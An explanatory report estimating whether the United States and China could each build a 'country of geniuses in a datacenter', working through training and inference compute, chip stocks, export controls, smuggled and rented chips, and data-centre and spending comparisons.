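# Could the United States and China both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter? Chips, electricity and the race between two AI powers

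## What is a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and why ask whether two states could have one?

"A country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of an AI that is better than top human experts in most fields and works on its own, faster than people do. Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, coined it in October 2024. The companies closest to building such a system are American and Chinese. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and supporters of that policy, including Amodei, hope it will delay China or stop it from building one. People in both countries disagree about whether the restrictions can do that, how much of a head start they give the United States, and whether the world would be more dangerous with two such systems than with one.

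### The definition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" because he finds the more common term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. His definition has six parts, and the first four describe the model's abilities. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing, so it could prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult program from scratch. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

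So far this describes one very good remote worker, and the other two parts of the description turn that worker into a country. The computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as people in an organisation do. Amodei based the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He based the number of copies on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. He also described limits on what the copies could do, because cells take time to grow, some data does not exist yet, and clinical trials need patients and permission.

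Companies build the leading models in both countries, and the definition doesn't mention a government. "The United States has one" therefore means that at least one company under American law is running one, and there could well be several.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* and added a thought experiment. He imagined 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and taking ten mental steps for each one of ours. He then listed what should worry a national security adviser: the newcomers' own intentions, their usefulness to terrorists, their usefulness to a dictator or a rogue company, mass unemployment, and the upheaval from so much change. He thought a competent official would call the situation "the single most serious national security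 threat we've faced in a century". His numbers give a sense of scale but are too inconsistent to calculate with. In the same passage he describes AI working hundreds of times faster than people, which fits neither the ten-to-one ratio nor the 10 to 100 times in his definition.

The early end of Amodei's forecast has slipped by about a year. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic expected it possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In June 2026 Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put it a year or two away if current trends hold. He has a stake in the forecast, because his company depends on it being roughly right.

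### One such country, or two

Within three months, the phrase was part of the debate about China. Amodei (2025) wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. Published on January 6, 2025, it used the phrase to call for strong export controls, which are US rules that require a licence to send certain chips, tools and technology abroad, or to let certain foreign firms use them. Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1 and apparently much cheaper. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell about 17%, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

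Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that they had not. He wrote that building an AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars at least, and will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's do not lower these requirements, because companies spend whatever they save on a smarter model. In his view, several American companies will certainly have the chips, while China's own chips will not be competitive any time soon. He concluded that whether China can also build such an AI depends on whether it can get millions of chips from abroad, which only well-enforced controls can prevent.

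If China gets the chips, the result is what Amodei calls a bipolar world, in which both countries have powerful AI and science and technology advance extremely fast in each. He doubts that the two would stay level, because China could turn more of its talent, money and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base to back them. If China does not get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies have such models. Since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become lasting.

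Each step is open to challenge. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei conceded that buyers can hide a trade of that size. His argument holds only if a trade twenty or a hundred times larger is much harder to hide and Chinese factories stay far behind. It also depends on AI that improves AI. In 2024 he expected that effect to be smaller than people imagine because other bottlenecks would take over. But in September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors.

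Anthropic now distinguishes the two worlds mostly by how many months China trails the United States, rather than by whether China has a country of geniuses at all. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes two scenarios, and China gets the technology in both. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China reaches in 2029 or 2030 what American companies release in 2028. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does.

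At least one engineer on the Chinese side fears the unipolar world more. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who imagines a future in which a few companies keep the most advanced AI for a tiny minority and everyone else has to use weaker models. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

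### Can't, won't or shouldn't

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why China and America shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter. The heading in the transcript has "can't" instead of "shouldn't". Amodei asked which he meant: "Why won't it happen or why shouldn't it happen?" Patel chose "shouldn't", and they went on to discuss the dangers, which for Amodei are mainly an unstable military balance and dictatorships that nobody can dislodge.

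Amodei never had to explain why two states won't each have a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and some of what he said suggests he thinks they will. He expects the technology to spread eventually, and he remarked that the other side is always catching up. He hopes democracies will have the stronger position when governments negotiate the rules. He put the odds of somebody building one within ten years at 90%. One of the few things he could imagine causing a long delay was an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories.

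"Can't", "won't" and "shouldn't" run together easily in this debate. Three questions come out of them.

1. Could both countries have one? This is about chips, memory, electricity, skill and smuggling.
2. How far apart in time would they get there? A gap of three months and a gap of three years both count as "both have one", but they are very different situations.
3. What would follow if both did? Here the matter is war, deterrence, repression, accidents, and whether the two governments could agree on anything.

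People who agree on one of these can disagree on the next. Someone may be sure that China will have a country of geniuses and still favour export controls to gain a year's head start. Someone else may expect the American lead to last and think that a bad thing, as Liu does.

### Chips, models and how to count them

*Compute* is the quantity of calculation available for AI, and people use the word for both a stock of chips and the operations they perform. A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training job in total FLOP.

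A model is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights* or parameters. *Training* creates the model by adjusting these numbers repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and then until it succeeds at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Models get better fairly predictably as they are trained with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The headline cost of a model usually covers only the last training run. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee about DeepSeek, pointed out that the company's figure of about $5 million left out the hundreds of experiments beforehand, the fine-tuning afterwards and the cost of running the model.

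Running the finished model is called *inference*. Training produces one model, and the country's population is the number of copies running at once, which depends on how many chips are available. A state could therefore have an excellent model but too little compute to use it on a large scale.

It could also get a model without training one, because a model's weights are stored in files that can be copied. Developers of an *open-weight model* publish the weights for anyone to download and run, as many Chinese companies do. A thief could copy weights that a company meant to keep private. *Distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on part of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights.

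To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak computing speed. The H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 more than 3,000 years, and 100,000 of them about twelve days. In practice, chips run below full speed, so training takes longer. US export rules use a related measure, *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, that is about 1,000 times 16, or 16,000.

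Peak speed is a crude measure of a chip's usefulness. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and it counts for only about 0.15 H100e, yet Amodei wanted it banned too, because it is efficient at inference. That efficiency comes from its memory. To produce each piece of text, a chip must read a large share of the model's weights, and a fast processor sits idle if they arrive slowly. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, delivers them quickly. China makes only small amounts of HBM, and large models need a lot of it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 35 H100s.

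The *frontier* means the most capable models that exist at a given time. The *capability lag* is the time between one side's best model reaching a level and the other side's best model reaching it. Amodei described such a lag when he judged DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. A gap in test scores is measured in points, and converting it to months requires assumptions about how fast scores rise.

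### The models of December 2026

Parts of Amodei's definition already describe systems in use. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI is surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. American models also do a growing share of the research that leads to the next ones. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1%, and that a typical OpenAI researcher's agents do 5.7 working days of labour each day. Chinese models are also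 strong. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and on its release in July it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The strongest Chinese model is now MiniMax-M4, which ranks twelfth on the December index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

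## How much computing power would it take?

A developer needs computing power to run experiments on how to train a model, to train it, and to run copies of it afterwards. The leading companies use far more computing power for experiments and serving users than for the final training run, but the debate about chips and China focuses on that run.

### The final training run

A fairly firm number for the training run has been available since early December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that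 the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks.

In training, an H100 might average 35% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For 81,000 of them the sum is:

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81,000 H100e about six weeks. OpenAI was using around 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. The run would have occupied less than 5% of those chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI's Denain and Wu (2026), assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, the run would cost about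 $120 million to $240 million.

The 35% utilisation is on the generous side. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the first stage of training and much less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends a lot of its time generating text. If half of the 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the same 81,000 chips would need more than five months. The chips could also need less time than estimated if the operations used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, noted in reply to backslashN that nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind of operation the company counted.

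Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, which may well be the strongest models. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably took more than 10²⁶, and he uses a trial figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, which would take the 81,000 chips four months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred that Mythos is about five times larger than its predecessors because its price is about five times higher. Both are outsiders' guesses, which Kaplan said tend to be too high.

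Better models have not always needed larger training runs. Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Most of its 2026 models are still below that threshold, though they could be several times larger than 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch did not expect the same of GPT-6.

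### The experiments behind it

Before a final training run, companies try out ideas on a small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a large run.

These experiments cost several times as much as the final training runs they prepare for. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, Z.ai $216 million and MiniMax $141 million, so the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes. The Chinese totals come from documents the two companies filed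 before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12% without it. The experiments' share of computing operations is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending, since chips sit idle more often between small jobs than during one long run.

If the final run uses a tenth of the total computing, developing a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes about 800 million chip-hours. That would occupy some 90,000 H100s for a year and cost roughly $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The estimate is loose because the percentages cover everything a company released in a year, and several models can share the same experiments.

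A developer that is catching up might avoid much of this expense. It can read what the leaders publish, train on their models' outputs (distillation), or learn that something is possible and work towards it. If so, it should spend a larger share of its money on final runs and a smaller share on exploring. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but it divided its spending much as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle whether followers spend less on exploring, so the cost of catching up remains uncertain.

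Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was split about equally between research and development and serving customers (inference) in 2025, while research had the larger share in 2024. If final runs still accounted for a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute. Any single run appears to take an even smaller share at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*. At the rental prices above, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost between 1% and 2.5% of that.

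Research and serving overlap more than these percentages suggest. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, and they include a separate category for inference inside the company. This category covers the coding agents that staff use and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A company whose own model does most of its research is already running part of its "country" on compute counted as research.

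### Copies per chip

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, describes a way to estimate a population of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by the amount that one worker uses. The hard part is finding out how much one worker uses.

A model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter involved by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these *active parameters* count. This count leaves out the extra work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows as the text gets longer.

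Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters. Each token then costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and a copy that writes 50 tokens per second uses 10¹³ FLOP per second. Suppose also that an H100 running the model averages 10% of its peak speed, or 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It can then run ten copies at once. In general:

copies per chip = (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

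Fifty tokens per second is about 2,250 words a minute, roughly fifteen times as fast as ordinary speech. This puts the copy near the slow end of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed. None of these inputs is well known for the leading models, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Copies per H100e | H100e for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation, 50 tokens per second | 10 | 100,000 |
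| 30 billion active parameters | 33 | 30,000 |
| 450 billion active parameters | 2.2 | 450,000 |
| 3% utilisation | 3 | 330,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 30 | 33,000 |
| 10 tokens per second | 50 | 20,000 |
| 300 tokens per second | 1.7 | 600,000 |

The inputs are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too. If a model has 450 billion active parameters (Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models) and generates 300 tokens per second at 3% utilisation, a single copy takes nine chips.

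An AI agent also reads far more than it writes. In the programming tasks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare hardware, the model receives an average of about 27,000 tokens of input per call and often writes only a short command in return (*AA-AgentPerf Methodology*). The 2 FLOP rule applies to tokens read as well as written. Servers avoid most of the computation by storing the results for text that the model has already processed, so only new text has to go through the network. An agent uses no computing power while it waits for a program to run, typically for about a second, and the chip can work for other copies in the meantime. Agents' work now dominates the traffic of commercial AI services, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), so a population estimate based on short chats would be too high.

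### When memory is the tighter limit

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption of 10% utilisation. An H100 at full speed would run a hundred copies of the example model, but it would manage only a tenth of that because memory cannot supply data to the processor fast enough.

Suppose a model has 800 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, with 100 billion active for each token. For every copy to produce 50 tokens per second, the chips must complete a step every 20 milliseconds. In each step they read nearly all 800 gigabytes of weights, because with dozens of copies running at once, almost every parameter is active for at least one of them. They also read each copy's *cache*, the stored results for the text that copy is working on. Suppose each cache is 5 gigabytes.

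An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, or 67 gigabytes in a 20-millisecond step. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for the model, and together they can read 1,072 gigabytes per step. The weights account for 800 gigabytes, which leaves 272 for the caches, enough for 54 copies, or about three per chip instead of ten.

Linking more chips together helps because they can share one set of weights. Sixty-four H100s can read 4,288 gigabytes in a step. The weights still take only 800 of those, which leaves enough for almost 700 copies, or about eleven per chip. With that many copies, the processors work at 11% of their peak. The 10% assumed earlier is therefore about what memory allows in a large, well-connected group of chips, if everything else goes perfectly. Longer tasks reduce the number of copies. If each copy needs a 20-gigabyte cache, the same 64 chips run fewer than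 three copies per chip.

Counting chips in H100e misses all of this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips can therefore run more copies than older chips with the same total H100e, and a country with fast processors but little high-bandwidth memory will run fewer copies than its H100e total suggests.

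### What other estimates give

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives the most careful published estimate. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be supplied, then multiplies this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With models as demanding as today's best, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as long as someone on a 40-hour week, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a less demanding Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

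To compare these results with the ten copies per H100e above, we have to convert the chips into H100e, which we can only do roughly. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, production from 2025 to 2027 will come to about 130 million H100e. Li and Bye's results then work out to 0.3 to 1.3 agents per H100e for the top models and about 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten copies per H100e is therefore reasonable for a model that needs little computing power, but perhaps ten times too high for the best models.

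Li and Bye counted working hours. They note that agents work faster than people but the quality of their work varies, and they warn that data centres may not be ready in time for the chips. It is also uncertain how long a model has to work on each problem. If a genius-level answer takes ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the same number of copies can answer only a tenth as many problems in the same time.

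### Having one and matching a rival's

A developer with 100,000 H100e, about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, could carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five weeks, or spend a year on experiments that end with such a run. Afterwards, the same chips could run a million copies of a model that needs little computing power. If the model needed as much as today's best models, the chips could run only about 30,000 to 130,000 copies, and a million copies would take roughly 1 million to 4 million H100e.

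The computing power needed to match a rival grows as the rival adds more. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a 17-fold increase, and Epoch expected the total to roughly quadruple again in 2026. Meanwhile, better methods were reducing the compute needed to train a model of any given ability. A state could therefore come close to having a country of geniuses while falling further behind its rival's.

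How much a smaller population matters depends on the work. All copies of a model are equally able, so 50,000 can find the same software flaw as 5 million if the problem needs skill more than numbers. The smaller population falls behind where results depend on the amount of labour. It is especially disadvantaged in AI research, because the experiments its copies design need chips from the same stock that runs the copies.

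All of this assumes that training the first country of geniuses will take about as much computing power as training a Claude model of 2026, but it may take far more. The models of 2026 meet only parts of Amodei's definition. In January 2025 he expected such an AI to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. That may be compatible with Kaplan's figure if Amodei was counting the whole research effort. A million H100s working for a year at 35% utilisation perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, and if a tenth of that went to the final training run, the run would use about 10²⁷. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

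A 100-day training run at 35% utilisation needs 33,000 H100e for 10²⁶ FLOP, 330,000 for 10²⁷ and 3.3 million for 10²⁸. A developer with 81,000 H100e would need more than a year for 10²⁷ FLOP and about eleven years for 10²⁸. It would do better to wait for methods that need less computing power, or for somebody else's model. If that model's weights are published or stolen, the developer needs only enough chips to run the copies.

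For developers that train their own model, running the copies is easier than training it. Developers generally enlarge a model and its training data together, so ten times the compute produces a model about three times as large. If each chip then ran three copies instead of ten, the 330,000 H100e that trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model could afterwards run about a million copies of it. A 10²⁸ FLOP training run alone would take about twice as many chips as OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. Only a developer on the scale of the leaders could attempt it, so any developer able to build a country of geniuses this way would nearly be able to match a rival's.

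## How much computing power does each side have?

At the end of 2026 the United States has between 27 and 39 million H100e on its territory. Chinese companies can use about 4.6 million, including chips they rent abroad. The American total is roughly six to eight times the Chinese one. Neither government publishes a count of chips, so both figures are outsiders' estimates, and the Chinese figure is much less certain.

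### How analysts count chips

Most estimates start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses revenue, prices and reported volumes to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e) by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The totals include chips that have worn out and new chips that may wait weeks or months before a data centre switches them on.

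The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it is now about 50 million. Figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, imply a lower total. IFP forecasts American output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, according to Feith's piece for the Hudson Institute. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip that counts for about 2.5 H100e, so this would add some 17 million H100e and bring the world total to about 37 million.

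Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so analysts can use customs records to trace where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. With a world total of 37 to 50 million H100 equivalents, these shares amount to 27 to 39 million for the United States and 3.7 to 5 million for China.

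A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and run a Chinese model, so its location doesn't show who owns or uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups chips by owner and finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from these and other companies.

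### China's official exaflops

The Chinese government publishes totals in exaflops (10¹⁸ FLOP per second). The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. The state planning commission counted more than 2,450 a month later, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026).

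A thousand H100s deliver about one exaflop on 16-bit numbers, so 2,450 exaflops could mean roughly 2.5 million H100e. But an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and about fifteen times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the same total could mean 1.2 million H100e if it was measured in 8-bit, or more than 36 million if it was measured in 32-bit.

Chinese figures have used more than one number format. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts the June 2025 total at 788 exaflops at 16 bits. Growth of 177% would bring that total to almost exactly 2,185, so the ministry probably still counts in 16-bit operations. However, a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025 was in 32-bit operations (Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*).

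Different agencies may also count different machines. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, twice the June figure, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If that total is measured in 16-bit operations, China would have had to install about 800,000 H100e in six months, nearly the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. The market researcher IDC had expected only 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025. The official series shows that China is building quickly, but it cannot be compared directly with an American total in H100e.

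### China's four sources of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source of China's computing power separately, counting chips up to about the end of 2025. It uses sales data for Chinese-made and legally bought chips. For smuggled and rented chips, it runs simulations that draw thousands of random values from plausible ranges.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
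| Home-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of this is inside China. That is close to Epoch's customs estimate of 2 million (10% of 20 million), although the two share some of the same sales data. ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their work, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. This second estimate involved a lot of guessing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

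Huawei made more than three quarters of the home-made total, and companies such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin made the rest. Later Huawei sales would bring the home-made total to about 1.1 million H100e by March 2026. These figures are based on the manufacturers' specifications, and nobody has shown publicly how well Chinese chips meet them in large clusters.

H20s make up almost half of the legally bought compute. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before sales stopped in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference, so China can probably run more copies on them than the table suggests.

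The ranges are widest for smuggled and rented chips, because that trade is hidden. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would raise China's total to about 3 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a broad range for renting, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound includes all of the big American cloud providers' chips that American labs don't use, so the true figure is probably much closer to the lower bound.

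Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, because the chips exchange data mainly with each other and it matters little if the engineers are a few thousand kilometres away. The newsletter ChinaTalk doubts that such training is possible, arguing that signals take too long to travel. One of its readers suggested that China's rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

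The most recent total is 4.6 million H100e, from an October 2026 IFP study summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It covers the same four sources, including about 1 million H100e of rented capacity. If it is as uncertain as ChinaTalk's total, the true number is between 3 and 8 million.

### The largest sites and the largest users

The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are all in one place. A country with many scattered chips can run plenty of copies of a model but may still struggle to train a very large one.

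One of China's largest AI sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all. Blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and three of the buildings appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled them with the chips it was selling about four months before each one opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

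The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or 1.1 million H100e. That is about a quarter of what IFP thinks all Chinese companies can use. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks if Huawei's chips reach 35% utilisation. Colossus 2 would need three days for the same run, and about a month for one of 10²⁷ FLOP.

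In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is about two years behind in computing power. The gap is growing because the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e for Horinger in early 2028. If that pace continues, the largest site will have about 5 million H100e by then.

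American computing power is also in fewer hands. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* of April 2026, Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, which is more than the total ChinaTalk gives for all of China. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all the computing power inside China.

The biggest Chinese user is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that it occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity in China. If it also had a fifth of the chips there, it would have had about 360,000 H100e, not counting those it rents abroad in places such as Johor in Malaysia. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and dozens of smaller developers share the rest. The government could order all these companies to pool their chips, but the pool would combine different makes in different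 cities, so it would be much better suited to running copies of a model than to training a single one.

### Capital spending

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, that is up to $185 billion a quarter. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double what they spent a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

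The Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, which spends more than any of the three companies included but publishes no accounts. Even if ByteDance spent as much as those three combined, the four American companies would be spending more than four times as much as the four Chinese ones. Neither side spends all of this money on AI chips, and Chinese companies construct buildings faster and more cheaply.

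Companies in both countries are running short of cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, for the first time on record. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI said in June that it expected the capital spending of the five big American companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. American companies have far more AI revenue to borrow against. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

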